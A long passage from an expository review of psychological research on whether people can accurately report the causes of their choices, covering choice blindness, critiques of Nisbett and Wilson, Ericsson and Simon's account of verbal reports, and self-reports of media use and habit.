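| Rating | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
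| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The observers' guesses about intelligence correlated at 0.98 with the real effects, so they were as accurate as the readers' reports. On the other three ratings, the guesses were about as inaccurate as the reports. Nisbett and Wilson thought this pattern made it very unlikely that the two groups had reached their answers by different means. If the readers had been introspecting, their reports should have differed from the guesses of people who had nothing to introspect on, at least where those guesses were wrong.

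Each correlation covers only five factors, so it has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. If the five factors are treated as a sample of everything that might influence such ratings, the sympathy correlation of 0.14 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.85 to 0.91. The readers were clearly poor judges of these five factors, but that is too small a sample to establish that people are poor judges of influences on sympathy in general.

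Adair and Spinner also object to treating the similarity between participants' and observers' answers as evidence that participants lack access to the causes of their behaviour. An observer who imagines meeting an attractive applicant may be drawing on her own reactions, not only on public theories. The two groups would also agree if both were right, as they were about intelligence. Their shared mistakes are better evidence for Nisbett and Wilson, because there is no obvious reason why introspection would lead both groups to err in the same direction.

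The theory also predicts when people should be accurate. They should correctly name an influence if they notice it and it seems a plausible cause, as long as no other plausible cause distracts them. Someone who has just been punched by a stranger, for example, will correctly explain why he dislikes the stranger. People should do worse with causes that seem too small for their effects. People with insomnia whom Michael Storms and Nisbett interviewed blamed stress or chronic anxiety and overlooked hot bedrooms, irregular hours and smoking before bed. Reports should also become more stereotyped as time passes, because people forget what was present and fill the gap with their own theories.

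Nisbett and Wilson accept that some private knowledge helps people explain their reactions. A man who knows that he loathes strangers who slap him on the back may explain his reaction to one better than an observer could. In their view, he is using knowledge of his past reactions, which he could in principle share with an observer, rather than observing the process that produced the new one.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

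In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, a study in which people explained choices they had not made. The researchers showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter handed them the photograph they had picked and asked why they had chosen it. On three trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

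Participants spotted only 13% of the swaps as they happened. The detection rate was no more than 26% even when the researchers included people who later said they had noticed something odd. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness". People who missed a swap usually explained why they had preferred the face they had turned down. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked was not wearing any. The researchers found no reliable differences in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of swapped and unswapped choices.

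Choice blindness occurs with food and drink as well as photographs. In a 2010 study by Hall and colleagues, 180 supermarket shoppers compared two jams or two teas, then sampled what they believed was their favourite again and explained why they preferred it. The experimenters had secretly switched the contents of the jars, and shoppers detected no more than about a third of the switches.

The earrings cannot have caused the man's choice, so something other than the real cause must have led him to mention them. This is strong evidence that people can give sincere and specific reasons without any access to what caused their choice, and that neither they nor their listeners need notice anything wrong. It is weaker evidence about unswapped choices, because a participant who receives the right photograph may remember what she liked about it and has no wrong photograph to mislead her. Even after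 a swap, some participants seemed to be explaining their original choice, as when they praised a smile although the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn.

If people normally remembered their real reasons, one might expect their invented reasons to sound vaguer or less certain. The lack of a difference is therefore some evidence for Nisbett and Wilson's view. But ratings of emotion and detail are crude, and a participant could say "I liked her eyes" whether they remembered that reason or invented it. A researcher could find out whether the eyes mattered in an ordinary choice only by changing the eyes or by testing whether they predicted the participant's other choices.

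### What happened at the stocking display

Ben Newell and David Shanks think the stocking study shows much less than it seems to. In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), they take up an argument Smith and Miller made in 1978. Shoppers usually looked at the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right. Suppose a shopper prefers each new pair if it seems at least as good as the one before. Since the pairs are identical, she will end up with the last one. She is comparing quality throughout, and position affects her choice only because it determines the order in which she looks.

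Taken literally, this rule would make everyone choose the pair on the right. A slightly looser version produces numbers close to the real ones. Suppose the shopper compares each new pair with her current favourite and, because there is no real difference, chance decides which seems better. The last pair wins half the time, since it has to win only one comparison. The third pair must win its comparison with the favourite and then beat the fourth, so it wins a quarter of the time. The first pair has to survive three comparisons:

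1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8

The last pair is thus four times as likely to win as the first, although no one has any preference for the right-hand side.

Newell and Shanks conclude that the shoppers could be right to deny that position influenced them and to say that they chose on quality. They compare the shoppers to a woman who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the one she saw on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day had unconsciously influenced her. They argue that to show an unconscious influence, the researchers would have had to ask shoppers whether they had compared the stockings one after another, and the shoppers would have had to deny it.

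This is a good defence of the shoppers' account of what they were considering, but a weaker one of their denial that position had any effect. In *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, their reply to critics, Shanks and Newell say that a reported factor is a cause of behaviour if the behaviour would not have occurred without it. By that test, position was also a cause, because rearranging the stockings would have changed many people's choices. The shoppers may have been right about their motivating reason but wrong about the influence of position, much as Sandis's distinction between reasons and causes would suggest.

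A philosopher who commented on Newell and Shanks's review asks why the shoppers did not describe this rule if they were following it. The philosopher answers that people are likely to confabulate when the stockings are identical. Nobody had a good reason to prefer one pair, so any reason a shopper gave was bound to be wrong. The philosopher considers this a poor test of introspection but admits that a fairer one is difficult to design, because it would need cases in which a person has a reason and researchers already know what it is.

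Nisbett and Wilson's companion study partly answers this objection. They asked 378 people to judge four nightgowns that really were different, so these people had something to introspect on. Again, people favoured the one on the right without mentioning its position. They may have accurately reported what they introspected and still missed the added effect of position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues more broadly that sceptics have misread the stocking study, because they confuse the causes of a decision process with the process that people introspect. That would defend introspection of the process itself, but it would not help a market researcher who wanted to know what made people choose the stockings.

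### Averages and individuals

In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller object that Nisbett and Wilson define causes in a way that prevents participants from observing them. In the job experiment, the effect of the spilled coffee is a difference between two groups of readers. Each reader sees only one version of the file, so she cannot observe that difference.

In an invented example, twenty readers learn that the applicant spilled coffee. Ten find it endearing and rate her likeability 6 out of 7, and ten find it off-putting and rate it 4. Their average is 5, the same as among readers who never heard about the coffee. The experimenters conclude that the coffee had no effect, and they count readers as mistaken if they say it raised or lowered their ratings. But all twenty could be right, because the opposite effects cancel out in the average.

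Smith and Miller also say that several of the studies by Nisbett and his associates used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalysed the data from Nisbett and Bellows, they found what they considered clear evidence that participants had access to their mental processes. However, a participant's report could match her rating because she inferred one from the other. For example, a reader who liked the applicant for her kindness might reason that the coffee must also have made her like the applicant, and report that it did.

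Nisbett and Wilson's defenders can also reply that a participant who says "the coffee put me off" is claiming that she would have liked the applicant more without it, although she has not seen the condition without the coffee. She would not need to see that condition if she could observe the coffee's effect on her directly. So the objection explains why her report may differ from the group average, but it does not show that she has a better source than a causal theory.

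Following the same person over time avoids the problem of group averages. A popular account on Edge, a website about science and ideas, describes a study in which women recorded their moods and possible influences on them each day for two months. At the end, they said how much each factor had tended to affect their mood. Their answers were unrelated to the patterns in their daily records. When a woman said that sex had a big effect on her mood, her records were as likely as not to show no effect. Strangers who guessed at the influences on a woman's mood were as accurate as the woman herself. This supports Nisbett and Wilson's claim for individuals, but the women had to summarise two months from memory, and two things that rise and fall together in a diary may not be cause and effect.

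Smith and Miller object, more fundamentally, that Nisbett and Wilson's position cannot be falsified. It can explain a wrong report as a lack of introspection and a right one as the product of a sound theory. Nisbett and Wilson would count a report as evidence of awareness if it were more accurate than an observer's, but they also say that a person may be more accurate because she knows more about her own history. Unless researchers can give observers that history or otherwise rule it out as the explanation, almost any result can be made to fit the position.

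### What a fair test would require

Newell and Shanks set four standards for a test of awareness. Embarrassment and guesses about what the experimenter wants should not be able to distort people's answers. The questions should concern the information that people actually used. Researchers should ask them during the decision or straight afterwards, before people forget, as Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had also stressed. Researchers should also help people remember, for instance by showing them the same material again. Newell and Shanks argue that many well-known demonstrations of unconscious influence fail at least one of these standards.

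Some experiments ask people to make many judgements from several pieces of information. In a 2003 study by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants learned to predict whether fictional candidates would suit a job from their scores on ability tests. Participants' ratings of each test's relevance sometimes failed to show what they had learned, and Evans and colleagues concluded that much of the learning had been implicit, meaning outside awareness. But participants gave these ratings only after 40 further predictions without feedback, and they did three such tasks in one session, each with tests labelled A to F, so they may have mixed up the tests. In a similar learning task, David Lagnado and colleagues (2006) asked people after every prediction how much they had relied on each piece of information. These ratings correlated strongly with the weights that the researchers estimated from the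 predictions.

Experts also seem to show more self-knowledge when the questions are easier to answer. When 13 stockbrokers stated how much weight they gave to eight facts about a company, their answers correlated at only 0.34 with the weights in their actual judgements. Clare Harries and colleagues (2000) asked doctors to recognise their weights instead of stating them. The doctors had decided whether to prescribe drugs such as cholesterol-lowering medicines to 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at twelve bar charts, one showing the weights in their own decisions and eleven showing colleagues' weights, and picked the three that seemed closest to their own. Their picks included the right chart 48% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

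Nisbett and Wilson had already considered evidence that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists have some insight into their judgements. They thought these experts might merely be repeating rules they had learned in training. This explains the doctors' result less well, because knowing the rules that every doctor learns could not help a doctor tell his own chart from a colleague's. He could still have recognised his chart from a belief about himself, such as that he worries more about blood pressure than his colleagues do. He might have formed that belief by noticing what he prescribes.

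Several psychologists rejected Newell and Shanks's wider conclusion that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. Some thought researchers should presume a decision is unconscious until proven otherwise. Shanks and Newell replied that reportable beliefs obviously affect behaviour, since a person who learns that a light switch is disconnected stops pressing it. They gave more weight to the objection that an accurate report might describe knowledge the person formed only after deciding. They agreed that it is difficult to show that the reported knowledge caused the decision, even when researchers ask at the time.

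### Later comparisons with observers

Follow-up work supports the original findings less firmly than their fame suggests. Wilson and Nisbett reported four experiments in 1978 in which people's reports were again highly inaccurate, but their paper is largely a fuller account of the original studies, so it is not an independent replication. Beauvois and Cambon's *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity* (1997) followed up the experiment by Nisbett and Bellows. Participants' reports did match the real influences when they had been told to memorise the information about the person, and Beauvois and Cambon attributed this accuracy to causal theories. That fits Nisbett and Wilson's account of how a report can be right, but it also shows that accuracy depends on how people approach the material.

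Other results contradict the claim that observers do just as well. Newell and Shanks cite three studies from the 1980s in which people explained their own responses better than observers did, and they consider this seriously damaging to Nisbett and Wilson's position. The studies do weaken the claim of equal accuracy, but people could have done better because they remembered earlier reactions. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested a stricter control for the stockbrokers: asking each one what weights a neighbouring broker used, and seeing whether that answer predicted the first broker's own judgements as well as his description of himself did. Morris and colleagues later used a related control, with observers who had seen all of a person's choices.

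## The case that accuracy depends on the process and on the question

Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* that how accurately people report their mental processes depends on what they were attending to and on what the researcher asks for. A person who has just multiplied 17 by 45 in her head can usually explain that she worked out 7 × 45 = 315, kept that number in mind, and added ten more 45s to get 765. But if asked how she added 3 and 4, she can say only that she knew the answer. Ericsson and Simon use sums like these to show why people report some processes better than others.

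### From attention to words

On their account, whatever people attend to enters short-term memory, which holds only a few items, perhaps four. People can put those items into words directly, but new ones soon push them out, though some reach long-term memory first. Storing a new item there takes about eight to ten seconds, and people may later fail to retrieve it or retrieve something similar instead.

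Many processes leave only their result in short-term memory. When people recognise a face or recall that 3 + 4 = 7, they have no intermediate steps to report. Practice can also remove steps that a person could once have described, so an expert may have less to report than a beginner. In a 1966 study by Dean and Martin, people learned pairs of items that they could link through a third item from an earlier list. Most said they had used such a link, but those who practised for ten extra rounds reported fewer links.

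A report can fail because the person never attended to the information or has since forgotten it. It can also fail because the question asks for something she has to work out, such as a summary of fifty decisions or the reason for one of them. She can answer that kind of question from general knowledge without consulting her memory, and her answer will sound much like one based on memory.

### Thinking aloud and explaining why

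Ericsson and Simon put most trust in thinking aloud, in which people say their thoughts as they work. Saying thoughts that are already in words should change nothing, while putting images into words should mainly slow people down. In a 1973 experiment, Karpf asked people to work out which feature marked the correct letter in a series of pairs that differed in size, colour and other ways. The 40 people who thought aloud solved as many problems as the 20 who worked silently, but took about 50% longer.

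Asking people for reasons can change what they do. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, players move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Gagné and Smith (1962) told some players to give a reason for each move. These players solved the practice puzzles in fewer moves than the others and did better on a harder puzzle afterwards. The request seems to have made them plan. The reasons they gave may have been accurate, but those reasons described a way of playing that the request had helped to create.

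People who think aloud without being asked for reasons generally don't mention any. A transcript of their thoughts therefore shows what they had in mind but is not a causal self-report, and the researcher has to infer what caused their behaviour. Ericsson and Simon prefer to leave this inference to the researcher, because people may theorise about their own behaviour without realising it.

The form of the question also affects how much an answer proves. If a researcher asks a man whether he tried to clear the top row of a puzzle first, he could say yes without remembering anything. If he mentions the top row unprompted, and his moves match what he says, his answer is much stronger evidence that he remembers. Questionnaires that list motives for watching television have the same weakness as the researcher's question.

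Where people report a specific thought at the time, their words and actions can match very closely. Dulany and O'Connell (1963) ran their own version of an experiment by Verplanck and Oskamp, in which people sorted cards into two piles and stated the rule they were using. People put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In the original experiment, words and actions had seemed to match less well. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people sorted about 72% of the cards correctly but stated a correct or nearly correct rule on only 48% of trials. Dulany and O'Connell pointed out that a guess has an even chance of being right. If people knew the answer on 44% of trials and guessed on the other 56%, they would be right on 44 + 28 = 72%. That 44% is close to the 48% of trials on which they stated the rule.

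### The reply to Nisbett and Wilson

Ericsson and Simon don't dispute Nisbett and Wilson's results, but they object that many of the questions required information that participants could never have had in memory. Like Smith and Miller, they point out that a participant can't remember a difference between her own group and another. Other participants had to predict how they would have reacted to a different version of a story, or answer long after the relevant thoughts had gone.

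Ericsson and Simon also reinterpret Maier's experiment with the two cords. The people who failed to mention the hint, a swinging cord, were those who described the solution as arriving all at once. Everyone who described more than one step mentioned it. Ericsson and Simon suggest that the hint passed through short-term memory too briefly for the first group to report it. This is possible, but the pattern may partly result from how the reports were grouped, since anyone who mentions the hint has already described one step before the solution.

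Ericsson and Simon's reply risks being circular. If a mistaken report is itself the evidence that someone did not attend to a cause, no mistaken report can count against their theory. They admit that they can only speculate about what people attended to in Nisbett and Wilson's studies. Their theory is easier to test when it predicts accuracy from something researchers can control, such as practice, delay or the wording of a question.

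The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people can know such things as their plans and the intermediate results of their thinking, which Ericsson and Simon expect to find in short-term memory. Nisbett and Wilson also say that their evidence does not rule out accurate reports if researchers interrupt a process, tell people beforehand to attend to it, and coach them in describing it.

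In *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, Hurlburt (1990) says his own method does all three. His participants learn to describe what they were experiencing when a beeper sounded. Some took half an hour to describe one second, and they often reported words and images occurring together, which makes him doubt that thinking aloud captures experience well. But he never asks them why they had the experience or what in their surroundings produced it. Even if his method gives excellent descriptions, it doesn't test the causal reports that Nisbett and Wilson found unreliable.

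### A hundred choices between homes or films

People who choose by comparing a few listed features probably attend to many of the causes of their choice. Morris and colleagues tested choices of this kind with online samples that matched the US population in age, race and gender. In two studies, people chose between imaginary rental homes that differed in features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, people chose between real films described by ratings for features such as plot, dialogue and cinematography. They had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked, so their choices had a small consequence.

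Participants had to wait seven seconds before each of their 100 choices. The experimenters told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not say that they would later have to report how they had chosen.

Besides rating the nine attributes, participants said whether they had used any of three shortcuts: deciding on a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute they cared about, or considering only which option was better on each attribute, not by how much. These shortcuts can be combined, so there are six possible methods, including weighing the attributes fully. Only 40% of participants weighed them fully.

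| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Same, for each person's three weightiest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Named the whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |
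| Observers' average correlation | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |

The reported weights for homes were very accurate, differing from the fitted weights by an average of only 0.12 to 0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1. For films, the average error was 0.21. A correlation of 0.57 means that the reported film weights account for about a third of the variation in the fitted ones (0.57² ≈ 0.32), so a researcher who relied on these reports would learn a good deal about people's film choices but miss much of what influenced them.

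People did less well when they had to say how they combined the attributes. About a third of the people choosing homes described every part of their method correctly, compared with the one in six expected from guessing. Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the analysis, because in simulations the researchers' procedure identified the right shortcuts only 80 to 90% of the time. Still, the result is roughly what Ericsson and Simon would expect, because a person choosing a home is likely to attend to its size but need not attend to the rule she uses to combine size with everything else.

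Experts had expected much less accuracy about the weights. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. But the experts' average forecast on the method question, 36%, was almost exactly right. They seem to have underestimated how well people know their own weights, rather than self-knowledge in general.

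### Whether accuracy shows introspection

The observers saw every choice, knew from the start what they would have to report, and earned a bonus for accuracy. The people who made the choices had no advance warning or bonus, but still did better. They were also 24 to 35% more likely than the observers to name the whole method correctly, although the statistical evidence for that difference is weaker. So people were not relying only on shared causal theories or the pattern of their choices.

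The design nevertheless made accurate reports easier. The computer displayed nine attributes for every choice, and participants reported on the same nine. Someone browsing a streaming service sees a title and a picture instead, and her choice may have a cause that nobody thinks to ask about. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers overlooked the effect of the stockings' position, but Morris and colleagues did not ask about position when they measured accuracy. They also randomised which home appeared on which side and excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. A participant could therefore have taken the right-hand home whenever two seemed equally good, without knowing it, and still reported her attribute weights almost perfectly.

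The instruction to pay attention is another difference from everyday life. It meets one of the conditions under which Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people might be accurate, so the study does not directly contradict them. It could also have encouraged people to adopt a clear rule, much as asking for reasons encouraged the Tower of Hanoi players to plan. The study had no version without the instruction, so its effect is unknown.

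Around half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing films. The scores of people who rely on one attribute are close to either 1 or 0. If someone gives all the weight to size, the correlation between her reported and actual weights is 1 when she says so and −1/8 when she names another attribute instead. Someone who decides always to take the bigger home is also reporting a plan she made, which Nisbett and Wilson agree people can do.

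Morris and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without these people, and the average correlations fell only slightly. To test whether people scored well just by knowing which attributes they had ignored, the researchers also dropped every attribute to which a participant had reported giving a weight near zero. The averages were still 0.75 and 0.80 for homes and 0.51 for films. These checks show that people knew more than which attribute mattered most, but not how they knew it.

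The most serious alternative to introspection is that people rely on private theories, which are beliefs they already hold about themselves. A woman who has long believed that she needs daylight could give that belief as the reason for a choice without having observed herself choose, while an observer would have to guess that she held it.

Morris and colleagues doubt this explanation for three reasons. Observers similar to the chooser did no better than other observers. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, although they should have had better theories about themselves. Choosing from a table of attributes is also unlike choosing a real home, so memories of past choices should have been of limited use.

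These arguments weaken the alternative, but it is still plausible. A person can be sure that she needs daylight without having rented many homes, and a stranger of the same age and background may not share or guess that belief. Morris and colleagues asked people how much weight they gave each factor only after they had chosen, but researchers could also ask beforehand. If the earlier reports matched the choices just as well, people would not need to have observed the process to describe it.

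They propose a different test, in which researchers change how people choose in a way those people would not predict. Subtle visual cues can shift how much weight people give to attributes. If someone could report that shift, her existing beliefs about herself would not explain her accuracy. The stocking and word-pair studies give some reason to expect that people would fail to report it.

The distinction may matter less to someone who only wants to know why people choose certain films. If the woman's belief about daylight guides her choices, her report is accurate and useful whether or not she observed the process. But she may go on reporting the belief after her choices have changed.

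### Guided interviews

When people explain a choice, they often start defending it. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) tested whether an interviewer could help people describe their choice instead. They repeated the choice-blindness experiment, again secretly swapping photographs three times for each participant.

For two of the swaps, the experimenter showed the wrong photograph immediately and asked why the participant had chosen it. For the third, the experimenter put the photograph face down and interviewed the participant first, asking them to return to the moment of choosing and recall what they had been seeing, hearing and feeling. Whenever the participant started justifying the choice or making general remarks, the experimenter brought them back to that moment. The experimenter judged whether the participant was reliving the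 choice partly by looking for slow speech and an unfocused gaze.

Participants detected 80% of the swaps that followed an interview. Without an interview, they missed most swaps, as people had in the original experiment. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that Nisbett and Wilson were right about people's usual lack of awareness, but that people can gain access to their decisions if someone guides them.

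The difference is large, and it suggests that people remember more about a choice than they say in their first explanation. But they only need to remember the face to detect a swap. A man may know that the woman he chose had short hair and still be wrong to think he chose her because of it.

The interview also changed several things at once. Participants spent longer thinking about the face they had chosen, and they described their choice before they could see the wrong photograph. In the ordinary trials, the wrong face was in front of them from the start and could supply new reasons. Describing a picture may alone improve memory for it. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment by Freund in which people who described scenes were much better at recognising them later.

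A stricter comparison would have other participants talk about the face-down photograph for just as long, without trained guidance. Researchers could also test causal self-reports by conducting the interview before people report their attribute weights in a task like the one with homes, and checking whether the reports become more accurate. Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), who defend guided introspection, concede in *On the possibility and reality of introspection* that an individual's report may be flawed if readers treat it as a complete and objective account of a cognitive process.

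### Whether training could help

People differed greatly in how accurately they reported what drove their choices of homes and films, from almost perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues could not predict these differences from tests of attention and reasoning or from questionnaires about self-insight. So people who feel that they understand themselves well do not necessarily give more accurate reports. Some of the variation is probably noise, because each person's correlation is calculated from only nine attributes. Testing the same people twice would show how much of the variation is stable.

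One possible explanation is that some people attend more closely to their own thinking while they choose. Many therapists try to train this kind of attention. Morris and colleagues suggest testing whether guidance or training makes people's reports more accurate, but they have not yet done so. For language models, *Self-Interpretability* (2025) found that fine-tuning made two versions of GPT-4o better at reporting their attribute weights.

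Training might make people's reports more accurate by changing how they choose. Ericsson and Simon describe an unpublished study by Baranowski in which psychologists made two series of clinical judgements. Those who had to explain their thinking during the second series took two to three times as long as those who worked silently. Formulas fitted to their judgements in one series also predicted their judgements in the other less well, which suggests that explaining had changed how they weighted the evidence. Similarly, someone who learns to report her film choices accurately might have started choosing by a simpler rule. Researchers would need to compare her choices before and after training to find out.

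## Habit, mood and memory in people's reasons for media use

A phone can log every time its owner opens an app, so researchers can check some of what people say about their media use against a record. The log shows fairly directly how much someone uses an app. If researchers also know where the person was and how she felt, the log can help them work out what triggered a particular use, but it shows very little about her purpose.

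Suppose a man opens Instagram at a bus stop. The log records that he opened it at 8.04 and stayed for six minutes. It doesn't record what he hoped to find, or whether he was bored, had felt the phone buzz, or always opens Instagram at that stop. He can be wrong about one of these matters and right about another. For example, he may believe he spends twenty minutes a day on Instagram when he spends fifty, but know that he uses it to keep up with his sister.

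### How much people use media

Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, gathered studies that had collected both self-reports and logs of people's use of phones, social media and other digital media. Across 66 comparisons the average correlation was 0.38, so reported use accounted for only about 14% of the variation in logged use (0.38² ≈ 0.14). The researchers could also compare average reported use with average logged use in 49 cases. Only three of the reported averages were within 5% of the logged ones, while 23 were too high and 23 too low, so a researcher can't correct a survey by assuming that everyone exaggerates.

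People's reports of their media use can correlate strongly with logs and still be inaccurate. In one small study of 45 people, heavier users tended to report more use, and reports and logs correlated at 0.87, but participants reported an average of 73 minutes while the logs showed 4. Logs have faults too, since some count an app running in the background as active use, but Parry and colleagues expect them to be less biased than people's estimates.

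Naab, Karnowski and Schlütz (2019), in *Reporting Mobile Social Media Use*, explain why the estimates are so poor. When someone opens WhatsApp forty times a day, the episodes blend into a general impression in her memory. If a survey asks how long she usually spends on it, she has to estimate from that impression, and she may then adjust her answer to make herself look better.

To see how much difference memory makes, Naab and colleagues surveyed 112 students at three German universities about their use of YouTube, WhatsApp and Facebook. Then for two weeks they texted each student three times a day, at random times, to ask about use in the past hour. Among students who used YouTube during those two weeks, survey estimates of a typical session averaged 37 minutes, while reports during the two weeks averaged 27. For WhatsApp the figures were 8 and 5 minutes, although the survey answers varied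 so much that this difference could be due to chance. The reports made nearer the time are probably more accurate, but they are still self-reports, and Naab and colleagues had no logs to check them against.

### What errors about amount mean for reasons

How accurately people report their viewing hours doesn't show whether they are right about their reasons for viewing. To estimate her hours, a woman has to add up hundreds of viewing sessions that she had no reason to count. To explain why she turned on the news tonight, she may only have to remember wanting the election result. On Ericsson and Simon's account, she could report that wish because she was attending to it, whereas she never had the running total in mind. Conversely, a man who sees on his phone how much time he spends on a game each week may have no idea why he keeps playing it.

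Errors in how much media use people report cause problems for research on their reasons, because researchers often test a motive scale by checking whether people with a stronger motive report more use. Suppose wanting company correlates at 0.30 with the hours people really watch. If reported hours correlate at 0.38 with real hours, and the errors are unrelated to wanting company, the researcher will find a correlation of only 0.30 × 0.38 ≈ 0.11 and may conclude that company hardly matters.

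Errors in how people report their media use may not be random. Parry and colleagues cite several studies in which accuracy depended on how much people used media, and one in which it was related to their well-being. If unhappy people overestimate their viewing and also say they watch to forget their problems, the two answers will correlate for the same reason as the self-described television addict's answers.

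### Reasons in general and reasons at the moment

Naab and colleagues also asked the students why they used each platform. In the survey, students rated how well each reason applied to their use of the platform. In reply to the text messages, they rated the same reasons for one recent use. The ratings ran from 1 (fully disagree) to 5 (fully agree), and students answered two questions about habit on the same scale.

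| Platform and reason | Survey average | Average at the time | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, to be close to others | 4.38 | 2.77 | 0.45 |
| WhatsApp, to exchange ideas | 4.95 | 3.70 | 0.37 |
| YouTube, to entertain myself | 4.63 | 3.58 | 0.00 |
| YouTube, to stay up to date | 2.78 | 2.18 | 0.60 |
| Facebook, to exchange ideas | 3.24 | 2.00 | 0.23 |
| Facebook, to inform myself | 3.38 | 3.30 | 0.17 |
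| WhatsApp, out of habit | 3.51 | 2.71 | 0.39 |

Students agreed more strongly with almost every reason in the survey. The gaps were especially large for reasons that fit a platform's reputation, such as entertainment on YouTube. Naab and colleagues speculate that students answering the survey drew more on a shared image of what each platform is for than on their own experience. In Nisbett and Wilson's terms, the students would have been applying causal theories about YouTube and WhatsApp to themselves.

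The gap in the averages is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because one question asks about single occasions and the other about use in general. A student might use WhatsApp to feel close to people on 44% of occasions and to arrange lifts and lectures on the rest. If she answers 5 on the close occasions and 1 on the others, her average is 2.76, almost exactly the students' average. Yet she could truthfully agree in a survey that she uses WhatsApp to be close to others.

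The correlations are more troubling. A student who often uses a platform for some reason should agree with that reason more strongly in the survey than other students do, but there was no such tendency for entertainment on YouTube. This may be partly because nearly everyone had agreed strongly in the survey, leaving little variation to correlate, and because the YouTube users each gave only three or four reports about it during the fortnight. Students differed more about using YouTube to stay up to date, and there their survey answers were a fair guide to their later ones.

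The pilot study suggests that people can get better at reporting their reasons for media use. After spending two weeks answering such messages, 27 students took the survey again. Their new answers were much more consistent with what they had reported at the time than their first survey answers had been. Naab and colleagues think the students had learned about their media use by observing it. The students may also have remembered their earlier answers and tried to match them.

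### Habits and the feelings people credit

Habitual media use does not require a motive on each occasion. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, trace habits to behaviour that was often rewarded in the same context. Once a habit has formed, the situation brings the response to mind regardless of the person's current goals, though habits and goals can also work together.

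Habit makes it easy to confuse the original reason for a behaviour with its current cause. Suppose a woman started opening Instagram on the bus because her friends posted every morning. They have since stopped, but she still opens it as soon as she sits down. If she says she does it to see what her friends are up to, she is giving the reason the habit formed, which may no longer be the cause of her behaviour.

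Asaf Mazar and Wendy Wood tested whether people overlook habit in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* (2022). In an online experiment, 809 adults recalled a good, bad or neutral memory, which was meant to affect their mood, and then practised pressing keys. According to USC Dornsife's *Wake up and smell the habit*, an account from the researchers' university, the experimenters then asked whether participants would stay and help with more trials. Participants answered by pressing a "yes" or "no" key. Those who had practised the "no" key heavily were more likely to refuse than those who had practised both keys equally, but people were more likely to attribute their answer to their mood than to the practice.

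Mazar and Wood also studied coffee drinking among 112 US college students. The students said tiredness mattered about twice as much as habit in getting them to drink coffee. They then recorded their coffee drinking and tiredness every two hours for a week, and habit predicted their drinking as well as tiredness did.

In both studies people overstated how much feelings affected their behaviour, even when they had an incentive to be accurate. They made the same mistake when explaining other people's behaviour. Nobody can introspect on someone else's tiredness, so those explanations must have come from a general belief that feelings drive behaviour. People's explanations of their own behaviour could easily have come from the same belief.

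There are reasons to be cautious about the size of these effects. A participant who meant to help could have hit the well-practised "no" key by mistake. If so, that participant was explaining a slip, much as people in the choice-blindness studies explained a photograph they had not picked. In the coffee study, a student who is exhausted every morning and drinks coffee every morning gives researchers no rested mornings for comparison, so they may attribute her coffee drinking to routine even if she would skip the coffee after a good night's sleep.

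Neither study involved media, and coffee has a physical effect that a television programme lacks. The findings make it plausible that people overlook habit in their media use, but that needs to be tested on media.

### Media habits and the word "addiction"

Naab and colleagues, drawing partly on 2010 work by the communication researcher Robert LaRose, apply the idea of habit to media choice. A familiar cue, such as a sofa after dinner or a pause in a conversation, spares people the effort of deciding, and they choose with little awareness or control. They may still depart from the habit if they are motivated and able to think about what they are doing.

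If this account is right, asking people at the moment of use may not reveal habit any better than asking them later. The students rated their choices as less habitual at the time than in the survey. Naab and colleagues take this to mean that people put more thought into each choice than they later realise. It is at least as plausible that the survey answers are more accurate. People notice little about an automatic act, so someone who has just opened WhatsApp may assume she decided to, while the survey prompts her to reflect that she opens it all day long. Only a measure of habit that does not rely on self-report could settle which answer is more accurate.

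Some people explain their use by saying they are addicted, which implies that cravings or a loss of control keep them coming back. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood examined this claim in two studies of 1,204 US adults, which Nature Asia's *Psychology* (2025) summarises. According to Net Influencer's *Most Instagram Users Overestimate Their Addiction to Social Media, Study Finds*, 18% of the 380 Instagram users in the first study called themselves addicted, but only 2% met the criteria for being at risk on the Bergen Instagram Addiction Scale. The scale covers six symptoms, such as urges and failed attempts to cut down.

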